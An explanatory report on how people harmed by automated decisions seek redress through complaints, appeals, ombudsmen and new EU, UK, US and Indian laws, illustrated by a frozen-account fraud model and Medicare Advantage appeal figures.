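# Informal redress for people harmed by AI decisions: complaints, appeals, ombudsmen and their fairness tradeoffs

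## What is informal redress, and how does it differ from going to court?

Redress is anything that puts a wrong right for the person harmed, such as a changed decision, money, an apology or a promise that the wrong will not happen again. Redress is informal when a person gets it without a court judgment, through a complaint, an internal appeal, mediation, arbitration, an ombudsman or an online dispute service. Alternative dispute resolution (ADR) is lawyers' term for ways of settling a legal dispute outside court.

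Banks, benefit agencies, employers and online platforms now use AI systems to help decide whom to pay, hire, suspend or refuse. People who think such a decision is wrong seldom go to court. Instead, they can fill in a form, call a phone line or perhaps go to an ombudsman. In *Enhancing human agency through redress in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Fanni, Steinkogler and colleagues (2022) argue that someone with a faulty radio could complain to the manufacturer and get a replacement or its value, but that people affected by AI decisions mostly lack an equivalent. Many of them bought nothing from the company that built the system and may not know the company's name.

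### The forms that redress takes

The usual vocabulary comes from human rights law. *Human rights and transnational corporations and other business enterprises* (2017), a working group's report to the United Nations General Assembly, sorts redress for harm by companies into five forms. Restitution puts the person back where she was before the wrong, as when an employer reinstates a woman it dismissed for being pregnant. For an AI decision, that usually means changing the decision. Compensation is money for financial loss and distress. Rehabilitation covers help such as counselling or retraining. Satisfaction includes stopping the abuse, finding out what happened, punishing those responsible and apologising in public. A guarantee of non-repetition is a commitment, backed by a change in practice, that the same thing will not happen again.

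In the cases the working group examined, compensation was the form of redress people most often sought and received. Apologies matter a good deal to people who have been harmed, but companies hesitate to give them for fear that a claimant will use the apology in court. Unlike the other forms, a guarantee of non-repetition mostly benefits people other than the one who complained. The working group also warned against confusing a good procedure with a good result, because a person can go through a fair process and get nothing useful from it.

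### A frozen account

Suppose a bank buys a fraud model from a software company. The software company is the developer, which builds the system, and the bank is the deployer, which uses it on people. The model scores each payment by how closely it resembles past fraud. If a payment scores above the bank's chosen threshold, the whole account freezes until a staff member reviews it.

One customer runs a savings club with her relatives. Every month they all send her money, and she pays the pot out to one of them. Money launderers also collect small sums from many people and quickly pass them on, so her payments get a high risk score. Her account freezes on the day her rent is due. Other customers who run savings clubs lose access to their accounts for the same reason, and none of them knows about the others.

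Firms commonly buy AI from outside suppliers. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey it ran with the financial regulator, found that 75% of firms already used AI. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reported that a third of all uses came from outside suppliers, up from 17% two years earlier, and that nearly half of the firms using AI had only a "partial understanding" of it. The employee who answers a customer's complaint may therefore be unable to find out why the model picked that customer.

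### The channels, from the complaint form to the court

The table lists the channels roughly in order of formality. Schemes differ from country to country, and the entries describe the usual case.

| Channel | Who decides | Whom the result binds | Public record | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal complaint | The organisation's own staff | The organisation, once the person accepts its offer | None | The organisation |
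| Internal appeal | Another employee or team in the same organisation | The organisation, under its own rules | Rare | The organisation |
| Mediation | The parties themselves | Both, but only if they sign an agreement | None | The parties, or a public scheme |
| Ombudsman | An independent office | The organisation in some schemes, nobody in others | Common, without complainants' names | The industry or the state |
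| Online dispute resolution | The parties, a neutral person or software | Depends on the scheme | Rare | Depends on the scheme |
| Arbitration | A private decision-maker | Both parties | Rare | The parties, in shares fixed by contract or rules |
| Tribunal | A specialised public panel or judge | Both parties, subject to appeal | Usual | Mostly the state |
| Court | A judge | Both parties, with state enforcement | Usual | The state and the parties; often the loser pays more |

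The customer would start with an internal complaint, telling the bank that it has treated her badly. An internal appeal is narrower, because she asks only that someone else at the bank decide afresh whether to freeze her account. Either could get her money back within hours, faster than any outside body can. In Britain, the rulebook of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the financial regulator, shapes this stage. Under the FCA's *Treating complainants fairly* (2021), a firm must promptly honour any offer that the customer accepts, and similar complaints it has received may be relevant when it assesses hers. A handler who looked for them might find the other savings clubs.

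The weakness of this stage is that the company judges complaints against itself. The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), which set out what states and companies owe to people harmed by business, state that a company cannot legitimately "both be the subject of complaints and unilaterally determine their outcome". They recommend that companies handle complaints through dialogue and, when a decision is needed, that an independent third party make it.

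In mediation, a neutral person helps the bank and the customer reach their own agreement but does not impose one. The customer might get things that a judge would be unlikely to order, such as a letter to her landlord or a named contact for the next freeze. In return, the bank may ask for confidentiality and a promise not to sue. The United Nations working group worried about confidential settlements between parties with unequal information, and wanted the non-sensitive parts published so that later claimants could compare their own offers with them.

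An ombudsman is an independent office that investigates complaints free of charge and recommends or, in some schemes, orders a remedy. A British bank customer can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which Parliament set up as an alternative to the courts. According to the Service's *How we resolve complaints*, a case handler reads what both sides have sent in and proposes an outcome. Most cases end there, but if either side objects, an ombudsman looks at the whole case afresh. Hearings are rare, and there is no cross-examination. The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances, which may differ from what a court would decide on the law.

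The final decision binds the bank only if the customer accepts it. If she does, she will probably lose the chance to sue over the same complaint. If she refuses, the bank doesn't have to do anything, and she may still be able to go to court. Neither side can appeal. A judge can review whether the ombudsman reached the decision rationally and by a fair process, but not simply whether it was correct. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Ombudsman decisions* is a public database of final decisions published since April 2013, with complainants' identities removed. Most cases end with the case handler's proposal, so there is no final decision to publish.

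Other offices have weaker powers. *Complaint against the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA)* (2017) is a letter to a fraud victim from the Complaints Commissioner, who reviews complaints about the regulator. If the Commissioner disagrees with the regulator's own complaints team, he or she can recommend an apology, a payment or some other action.

Online dispute resolution (ODR) handles disputes mainly through a website, with or without automated steps. The site may host a negotiation, a mediation or a ruling, so ODR is more a medium than a separate kind of justice. Our customer might answer questions, upload her bank statements and receive a proposed settlement, with a human stepping in only if she or the bank rejected it.

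In arbitration, a private decision-maker, usually named in a contract, makes a binding ruling. In the United States, the terms of the customer's account might leave her no other option. Judith Resnik's *Diffusing Disputes*, an article on American law, points out that arbitration clauses cover hundreds of millions of consumers and employees, almost none of whom ever start an arbitration. Resnik also objects to the secrecy of the process, which prevents the public from judging how private decision-makers treat people. An arbitrator could award the customer her losses, but the next savings club would probably never hear about it.

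A tribunal is a specialised public body that decides one class of dispute, such as social security or employment, with simpler procedures than an ordinary court. It is only partly informal, because its rulings are formal and binding but people often appear without a lawyer. A tribunal would not normally hear a dispute with a private bank. If a state agency had stopped her benefits because of a similar model, a tribunal might well have been her main route to redress.

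The last channel is the court, where a judge could order the bank to disclose documents about the model, award damages and, in a suitable case, forbid a practice. The judgment would be public, and other customers could cite it. The working group thought courts should be able to redress, prevent and deter harm, while other channels might only redress and prevent it. But the Guiding Principles list what keeps people out of court: the cost, the difficulty of finding a lawyer, and the lack of ways to combine many small claims. A customer who paid rent late and lost a few days faces all of these barriers.

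### Correcting one decision and correcting the system

If the bank unfreezes the account, apologises and compensates the customer, it has corrected only one decision. When the savings club pays out again next month, the model will give the payment the same high score, and the account may freeze again. Correcting the system means changing something that applies to everyone, such as the threshold, the policy of freezing a whole account over a single payment, the time staff take to check, or the model itself. The bank controls the first three, but the model usually belongs to the developer. The savings clubs are an example of systemic failure, a fault in the system or its rules that produces the same error for many people.

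The Financial Ombudsman Service's decision *DRN-6048841* shows how far apart the two kinds of correction can be. On 1 October 2025, the bank Kroo flagged a customer's regular standing order to another account in his own name. The payment was genuine, but Kroo restricted the whole account of the customer, Mr H, from 3.20am until 5.07pm, so other payments failed too and he had to make eleven by hand. Kroo gave him £40 as a gesture of goodwill. The ombudsman accepted that the automated system had been wrong about the payment but rejected the complaint. He reasoned that no detection system is entirely reliable, that a human check had put the matter right as intended, and that it was not for him to tell Kroo how to set up its fraud detection.

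So an error by the model does not necessarily mean the bank did something wrong. This makes it harder to use ombudsman decisions to measure how well an AI system works. Mr H's complaint, for example, is recorded as not upheld, although the system misjudged his payment.

Even a customer who wins a complaint at the Financial Ombudsman Service may not get the bank's systems changed. In *DRN-5187811*, HSBC left an account blocked for five months after finishing its initial investigation of two fraudulent withdrawals. The fault lay in the bank's handling, not in a model. The customer received £500 and interest, but the ombudsman explained that she could not make HSBC change its systems or processes. In *DRN-3692154*, the ombudsman awarded £75 for poor service after a fraud block but left the bank's systems to the regulator, adding that a bank need not give specific details of why its systems flagged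 a transaction. In *DRN-5973684*, a Halifax customer objected that "the policy itself is wrong", and the ombudsman declined to respond to the point, again because the regulator is responsible for the rules for banks.

This division of labour is defensible. The regulator does its part through the FCA rulebook, which requires firms that handle complaints to take reasonable steps to find and remedy recurring or systemic problems. A firm might do so by analysing what caused individual complaints, checking whether the same causes affect products that nobody has complained about, and correcting them where reasonable. For the savings clubs, the outcome therefore depends on whether the bank does this work and whether its findings reach the developer, because the duty falls on the firm that answers the complaint, which is not ordinarily the software supplier.

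### What cheapness, privacy and individual attention cost

A process without lawyers, hearings or cross-examination is cheap and fairly quick. The Financial Ombudsman Service aims to answer within 90 days of receiving a complete file. But lawyers, hearings and cross-examination also let a weaker party test what a stronger one says. The bank holds the model's scores, the staff notes and the record of other freezes, while the customer has her statements and her own account. Scholars have long disputed how much the lack of these procedures harms weaker parties in practice.

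Privacy also involves a tradeoff. Few people want strangers to read that a bank suspected them of laundering money. But if every case stays private, the savings clubs cannot find one another, and journalists and rival banks with the same model cannot see the pattern. As a compromise, the United Nations principles call for protecting individuals' identities where necessary while releasing statistics and case studies.

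A remedy for one person can also be in tension with a correction for everyone. An ombudsman can weigh the customer's missed rent and her distress, but a decision based so closely on her circumstances offers limited guidance for the next case. Improving the bank's model would help people who never complained, but would come much too late to pay her rent. A bank that relaxes its threshold to avoid flagging savings clubs may also let some real fraud through.

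### Two views of what complaints do

On one view, informal redress is a source of feedback. The Guiding Principles say that companies can identify systemic problems by analysing patterns in complaints and adapt their practices, and they make continuous learning one of the tests of an effective scheme. The British root-cause duty is based on the same idea. A bank can also learn from published cases about other banks. The FCA's *Complaints and root cause analysis*, a review of how firms carry out that duty, describes a smaller firm with few complaints of its own that looked for signs of harm in ombudsman decisions, the regulator's letters and industry news.

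The rival view is that informal redress settles grievances one at a time and so relieves the pressure that might have forced a change. Nader's *Disputing Without the Force of Law* (1979) argued that American schemes for handling consumer complaints reinforced the inequality between buyer and seller, and that no amount of strengthening would let a case-by-case approach remedy all the harms people complained of. The related study *No Access to Law* concluded that outside complaint handlers are of limited use without the force of law. The Financial Ombudsman Service has that force, so part of the criticism doesn't apply to it, but Mr H's case suggests that the rest does. Even a conscientious complaints team that promptly unfreezes every account could keep a bad model in service for years.

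The two views predict different outcomes at the bank. If complaints work as feedback, staff will notice that savings clubs keep turning up, the bank or the developer will change something, and wrongful freezes will fall for all these customers, including those who never complained. If complaints are absorbed, the people who complain will get their accounts back, perhaps with a little money, while other customers' accounts will keep being frozen at the same rate. A drop in complaints would not show which view is right, because customers also stop complaining when they give up or move to another bank, as Mr H did. The bank would need to know the rate of wrongful freezes among customers who did not complain. It could estimate that rate by checking a random sample of frozen accounts, but not from the complaint files alone.

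## Which channels now exist or are proposed for AI decisions?

The bank customer with the frozen account could complain to the bank and then to an ombudsman because banking already had those channels. A job applicant rejected by an employer's screening software often has no ombudsman. Lawmakers have started to fill such gaps with rights that apply to automated decisions in general. Most of these rights entitle a person to an explanation or a review from the organisation that made the decision, and a regulator enforces them. The regulator can usually order the organisation to obey the law, but a person who wants compensation generally has to sue.

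| Law | Who may complain, and about what | To whom | Power to order a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, Article 22(3) | A person subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects | The organisation, then the data protection authority | The authority can order compliance; a court can award compensation |
| EU AI Act, Article 85 | Any person or organisation, about any breach of the Act | The market surveillance authority | The authority can act against the system, but awards the complainant nothing |
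| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A person subject to a decision that relies on a high-risk AI system | The deployer | None; the deployer owes an explanation |
| EU Platform Work Directive | People who work through an app, about decisions such as suspension or refused pay | The platform | The platform must correct an unlawful decision or pay compensation; courts can enforce this |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Anyone, about the handling of their personal data | The organisation, then the data protection regulator | The regulator can order compliance; a court can award compensation |
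| California's automated-decision rules, binding from January 2027 | Consumers, workers and job applicants, about a significant decision | A human reviewer, if the business offers an appeal | The reviewer can overturn the decision; state authorities can fine the business |
| India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023, not yet fully in force | A person whose data an organisation handles | The organisation, then the Data Protection Board | The Board can fine and give directions, but cannot award compensation |

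### Human review under European data protection law

The oldest of these rights is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) lists conditions that make such decisions lawful, including the person's explicit consent, a contract and a member state's approval. When the decision rests on consent or a contract, Article 22(3) gives the person the right to have a human intervene, to give her side and to contest the result. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski, quoted in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), calls this "a right to an opportunity to be heard". If national law permits the decision, as it may for taxes or benefits, that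 law must include its own safeguards.

The right in Article 22 has a large gap. It does not apply when a bank employee refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation, as long as the employee does more than rubber-stamp it. A company can therefore avoid the rule by having an employee actually make the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, which treated a credit agency's score as itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

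To contest a decision, a person also needs to know how it was made. In February 2025 the same court ruled on an Austrian case in which a phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about ten euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. It held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data. A company that claims trade secrets must show the material to an authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, treat this ruling as part of a European right to explanation, together with Article 22(3) and the newer AI Act.

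If the organisation refuses to reconsider, the person can complain free of charge to the national data protection authority. The authority must tell her the progress or outcome of her complaint within three months, and she can go to court if it doesn't.

These rules may change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of a package to simplify digital law. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, objected in its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, an early compromise text among the member states dropped the change. The member states settled their position on the package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Article 22 stays as it is until the member states and the European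 Parliament adopt a final law.

### Complaints and explanations under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds two rights that apply even when a human makes the final decision. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the current wording of both. Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices AI systems on sale and in use. The complainant needs no personal stake, as the law firm Steptoe points out in *EU AI Act Decoded*, so a charity could complain about a hiring tool that has never assessed any of its staff. The authority must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work, but the Act does not oblige it to reply.

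Article 86 is narrower. It gives a person the right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk systems include those used for hiring, credit scoring and assessing benefit claims. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The borrower refused by a bank employee on an AI system's recommendation is therefore entitled to an explanation, but not a new decision, under Article 86, although she has no right to human review under the GDPR.

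Article 86 would not help the savings club. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers credit scoring but expressly excludes AI that detects financial fraud, so a bank in the EU could freeze the same accounts without owing anyone an explanation under that article. A customer there would have to rely on the GDPR instead, and show that the software froze her account without real human involvement.

Even a borrower who gets an explanation may find it of little use. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses credit scoring to argue that methods for generating explanations are inadequate and that courts should read "explanation" broadly enough to require the lender to justify its decision. If a lender tells a woman that her short employment history lowered her score, she learns which factor counted against her but not whether the lender had a good reason to weight it so heavily,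 which she would need to know to dispute the result.

### How the 2026 amendments affect these rights

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment left the wording of Articles 85 and 86 unchanged but postponed much of what they depend on. Both articles apply from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 (Holistic AI, *Article 113*). But the rules that classify uses such as hiring and credit scoring as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, as do the duties of the companies that build and use these systems. A lender could argue that until then no system is legally high-risk, so it has nothing to explain. An authority that receives an Article 85 complaint also cannot enforce those duties before they apply, though it can already act on the Act's outright bans.

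The omnibus also set new dates for Article 26(11), which requires deployers to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them, as Digital Policy Alert records. This requirement now starts in December 2027 too. Until then, a job applicant may have no way of knowing that there is an AI system to ask about.

Older systems may be exempt for much longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the new start date only if their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of the same model. A bank that keeps using an unchanged credit model from 2026 could therefore claim that it never has to give an Article 86 explanation. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, so people refused benefits may eventually be better protected than people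 refused loans.

The omnibus also changed who handles some complaints. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, now has sole charge of AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, with exceptions for financial institutions, law enforcement and some other fields. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. If a company sells a hiring assistant based on its own language model, a complaint about the developer goes to the AI Office, but a complaint about an unrelated employer that uses the assistant still goes to a national authority. A rejected applicant may not know whether the developer or the employer made the mistake, or who built the underlying model.

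The AI Office may open an inquiry after an Article 85 complaint. It can order a company to comply, make the company's promises binding and impose fines, which go into the EU budget. It must publish these decisions with the company's name. When a national authority refers a case, the AI Office has four months to say whether it will act, but there is no such deadline when an individual complains.

Refusing to explain a decision may also cost a company little. The Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for a list of breaches, but the list does not include breaches of Article 86. The AI Office can impose these fines for any breach in the cases it supervises. In other cases, the penalty depends on each member state's rules. When an authority sets a fine, it must consider what the company did to reduce the harm people suffered, which gives companies an indirect incentive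 to help them.

### Is the AI Act's redress too weak?

In *Europe Is Looking To Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them*, Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2026), two lawyers at the digital rights group Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, call redress a core weakness of the Act. They object that the complaint procedure gives complainants no procedural safeguards, requires neither an investigation nor a response, and does not provide for court review of the authority's actions. They wrote in March 2026, while the omnibus was still under negotiation, and the final text addressed none of these objections.

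*Recital 170* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's website, states that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" to people harmed by AI systems, and that the right to complain adds to those remedies. This position has some merit. A person can use the GDPR against a bank whether or not the AI Act covers the bank's software, and a second complaint system with its own deadlines might send people to the wrong office.

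Lazaro Cabrera and Maier reply that the other laws have limits too. The GDPR gives people rights against both companies and regulators, but when several firms have built and trained a system, it can be hard to tell which is responsible. Discrimination law can shift the burden of proof to the defendant, but only after the claimant makes a preliminary case, which is difficult if she cannot see how the software works. Consumer groups can sue on behalf of many people, but this is expensive and funding is scarce. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let potential claimants obtain evidence before suing, but withdrew it in 2025. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, a claimant can get evidence only once a case is in court, so she may have to decide without it whether to accept a settlement.

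The critics have the stronger argument on informal redress. Apart from the GDPR, the remedies they examine mostly lead to court, where few people with small losses go. The omnibus offers some help in discrimination cases by letting public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain documents about an AI system through the market surveillance authority. An equality body could therefore see material that a rejected applicant could not. But most of that material will not exist until December 2027, when developers must start producing it.

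### Platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive sets much stronger rules for people who drive, deliver or do other jobs through an app, whether they are employees or self-employed. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing, with reasons, within two weeks. Member states had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026, and workers in a country that missed the deadline may not yet be able to use all of it.

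If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is no longer possible, pay adequate compensation. It must also take steps to prevent such decisions in future, if appropriate by changing the automated system or ceasing to use it. No other law in the table links one person's successful complaint so directly to fixing the system. A courier locked out because of faulty location data could get his account back and also trigger a legal duty for the platform to fix the fault, even if no other courier complained. The effect of this duty depends heavily on whether anyone checks that the platform has complied.

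### Britain, the United States and India

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now lets companies use software alone to make most of their serious decisions about people, as long as the decisions do not rely on sensitive data such as health records. The person must be able to learn about the decision, comment on it, get human intervention and contest it. These rules took effect in February 2026. Since June, every organisation that handles personal data has also had to make it easy to complain, for example with an online form, and to acknowledge a complaint within 30 days. It must then respond without undue delay, but has no fixed deadline for a final answer.

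The complaint duty adds little for a British bank customer, who could already go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can award money. It matters more to a would-be tenant rejected by a letting agent's software. If the agent rejects her complaint, she can take it to the data protection regulator. The regulator can order the agent to follow data protection law but cannot award her damages or get her the flat.

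In the United States, rights depend heavily on the state. California's privacy regulator has made rules for technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgment in decisions about credit, housing, education, jobs and health care. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must generally let people opt out of it, but in many cases they can choose instead to offer an appeal to a human with authority to overturn the decision. The rules cover larger companies and do not apply to public agencies, so they do not help a Californian whose public benefits are cut by an algorithm. Much of the data that banks hold is also exempt, because a federal law covers it.

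Colorado went further in its AI Act of 2024, which required deployers to let people correct wrong data and appeal adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible. Only the state's attorney general could enforce it. Amid pressure for a rewrite, legislators postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026. Because its terms have been in dispute for so long, the 2024 text is more useful as a model than as a guide to what Coloradans can do today.

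India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 gives people a way to complain but, as Darapaneni and colleagues observe, no right to an explanation. A person must complain to the organisation first and can then go to the Data Protection Board. The government is bringing the Act into force in stages, and the right to complain starts in May 2027. Someone refused a loan will then be able to object to how the lender used her data, but may have to do so without knowing how the data affected the decision.

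Most countries offer less. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) examined 135 countries and found independent oversight bodies for AI in only 28. Fewer than one in five governments disclosed their own use of AI. The index attributes about two-thirds of the enforceable protections gained since its first edition to the EU's AI Act, so weaknesses in that law account for much of the weakness in protections worldwide.

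### People with no account or contract

Most of these channels assume that the system's decision was about the person it harmed. Suppose it was a cousin's turn to receive the savings club's money when the bank froze the organiser's account. The cousin may miss her own rent, but the bank made no decision about her, and she may not be its customer. She has no claim to human review or an explanation. Her best hope is that the organiser complains successfully.

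A person whom an AI system depicts or describes may never have dealt with the developer or the user. The omnibus deals with one harm to such people. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Developers break the ban if they design a system for this purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable result and they have not taken reasonable precautions. A woman who finds a fake nude picture of herself can complain under Article 85 without having an account anywhere. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. But Article 85 gives her no right to have the picture taken down or to receive money. For those she must turn to other laws, such as national rules on privacy and a person's image.

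AI companies' own channels mostly serve their users. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, let people appeal the closure of their accounts and accept reports of harmful output. An appeal can work well for the account holder, because the company made the decision and can reverse it. It does not help someone whose loan application a bank rejected with the help of the company's model, because the developer cannot grant the loan. A report of harmful output could in principle reach the people who can change the model, but the person who sends it has no general right to learn what they did with it.

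The EU's Digital Services Act requires an online platform that removes a post or suspends an account to tell the user, without being asked, what facts it relied on, whether it used automated means and how to seek redress. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) calls this statement of reasons the most developed existing example of a record with prescribed content for each decision. A borrower's right under Article 86 of the AI Act is much vaguer, and she has to ask for the explanation.

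### Proposals for an AI ombudsman

Existing ombudsmen each cover one industry or part of government, so many people affected by AI systems are left out, and no office receives all the complaints about a widely used system. If three banks and a letting agency bought the same faulty model, complaints about it could end up in several places, and the developer might hear of none of them. A single ombudsman for AI could bring these complaints together.

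In 2022 a white paper from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed an ombudsman for AI. According to Route Fifty's *Make AI accountable by adding redress tools, researchers say*, the ombudsman would be an "independent arbiter of disputes or complaints" and would keep a public record of AI incidents, so that regulators could follow trends and developers could learn from one another's mistakes. The white paper also noted that civil society groups' own research had uncovered most of the harmful or biased systems found in recent years, and recommended that governments empower such groups to bring actions.

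In March 2026 Boris Chernyshov, a deputy speaker of the lower house of Russia's parliament, wrote to the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, to suggest a federal commissioner for people's rights in dealings with AI. According to www1.ru, the commissioner could hear complaints from individuals and organisations about AI decisions, help settle disputes before they reach court, analyse errors in algorithms and advise government bodies. Chernyshov argued that AI was already common in public services and business but people had no mechanism to protect their rights. His proposal is not a bill, and the tasks he listed do not include ordering anyone to reverse a decision.

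In Canada, Bipin Kumar Badri Narayanan has proposed an AI Ombudsperson Office to investigate complaints, a national platform for reporting AI incidents, and clearer liability laws. He argues that Canadian law focuses on how companies build AI and neglects what happens once they put it to use. The platform would track problems and help regulators respond, so regulators would presumably handle enforcement.

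All three proposals sensibly try to combine helping individuals with learning about faults. But to find out why a model refused someone, an office's staff would need more than complaints. They would need the developer's documents and test results, and probably the right to run the model on other cases. If the office could only make recommendations, it would also depend on the developer's willingness to change a system that may be working well for most of its customers. An AI ombudsman would know less about lending than a financial ombudsman does, and a borrower with an ordinary complaint about a bank might have to find out whether software was involved before she knew where to send it.

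## How many harmed people complain, and who is missing?

Any complaint channel, including an AI ombudsman, helps only the people who use it. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) describes three steps by which a harmed person comes to complain. The first, naming, is seeing that an experience has harmed her. The second, blaming, is holding someone else responsible and believing that something could be done about it. The third, claiming, is telling that person or organisation and asking for a remedy. If she gets a refusal, a partial offer or a long silence, she has a dispute.

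Their example was shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation. They used to take it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years in the job. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease and a basis for compensation only when the workers started to see their condition as a problem. A worker who knew he was ill still had to blame his employer or the insulation's manufacturer, and then make a claim.

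Felstiner and colleagues argued that few harmful experiences ever become disputes and that most people drop out early. They don't notice the harm, or they blame nobody, or they complain to friends but not to whoever is responsible. Noticing the harm, which the paper calls naming, may matter most, but it is hard to study because asking people about their symptoms may make them notice that they are ill. Researchers can sometimes avoid this problem by using records, such as loan documents that show which house buyers have unfair loans. The same should work for automated decisions, since software can log every case, but the organisation that made the decisions usually holds the logs.

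### How AI gets in the way

People often do not know that software played a part in what happened to them. Pittsburgh started using a predictive policing algorithm in February 2017, but the public learned of it only in October 2018, from a paper by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. During those 20 months, a resident who saw more police on her street had no particular reason to suspect an algorithm, let alone complain about one.

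Even someone who knows about the software sees only her own result. The tutoring company iTutorGroup used hiring software that rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age. Each rejection looked ordinary to the applicant, and the discrimination showed only when someone put the cases together. Likewise, a savings club organiser whose account is frozen may put it down to bad luck and not think the bank has wronged her.

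People find it harder to assign blame when several organisations share the work. Teachers in Houston risked losing their jobs over poor ratings from an algorithm that their schools used and the SAS Institute had developed. Some suspected that the ratings were unfair, but they could not check because the SAS Institute treated the algorithm as a trade secret. A person in this position may blame the employee who gives her the bad news, even though that employee often has little control over the system. Or she may blame herself if she assumes that the computer's decision was justified.

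People who do make a claim may not be taken seriously, or may even be accused of lying, and few would go through that for a small loss. When customers alleged that the Apple Card gave women worse credit terms than men with similar finances, one of them complained that "no appeal worked". After an Instagram user described a troubling conversation with Tessa, a chatbot run by the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States, the association's vice president of communications publicly accused the user of lying, then deleted the comment and retracted it after other users objected.

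### Appeals against Medicare Advantage denials

Figures on naming and blaming are scarce because nobody records the people who never noticed a harm. Claiming is easier to measure, and some of the best figures come from American health insurance. Medicare is the public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, and more than half of its members now choose Medicare Advantage, a version run by private insurers. These insurers require prior authorization for many expensive treatments, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it.

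The table uses the latest full set of figures, from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy organisation KFF of data that insurers must give the government. The numbers of appeals and reversals are calculated from its percentages.

| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Number | Share of all denials |
|---|---|---|
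| Requests decided | 52.8 million | – |
| Denied in full or in part | 4.1 million | 100% |
| Not appealed | about 3.6 million | 88.5% |
| Appealed | about 470,000 | 11.5% |
| Overturned in full or in part | about 380,000 | 9.3% |

Patients and doctors who appealed won 80.7% of the time, but they appealed so seldom that insurers reversed fewer than one denial in ten. Many of the other denials may have been correct, and some patients no doubt accepted a different treatment. Still, complaining is comparatively easy in this setting. The doctor who requested the treatment learns that it was denied, knows which insurer denied it and can file the appeal for the patient. A job applicant ruled out by a hidden score has none of these advantages, so such applicants probably complain even less often.

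KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests in 2025 and overturned 67% of the denials that people appealed. Insurers do not have to publish how many appeals they received, so readers cannot calculate from these figures what share of all denials they reversed. The 2025 figures cover fewer insurers than the earlier ones, so the lower overturn rate is not evidence of a decline.

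Overturn rates can also exaggerate the differences between services. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives federal inspectors' figures for three kinds of care after a hospital stay. Insurers overturned 95% of appealed denials for skilled nursing facilities, 43% for rehabilitation hospitals and 36% for long-term care hospitals. But patients appealed only 18% of the denials for nursing facilities, compared with 31% for rehabilitation hospitals and 36% for long-term care hospitals. Multiplying the two rates shows that insurers reversed about 17% of all denials for nursing facilities and about 13% for each type of hospital.

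### What part did algorithms play?

These figures don't separate out decisions made by AI. Insurers report how many requests they refused, but not whether software recommended the refusal or whether a doctor would have refused anyway. The evidence that algorithms contributed is indirect, and most of it concerns UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer.

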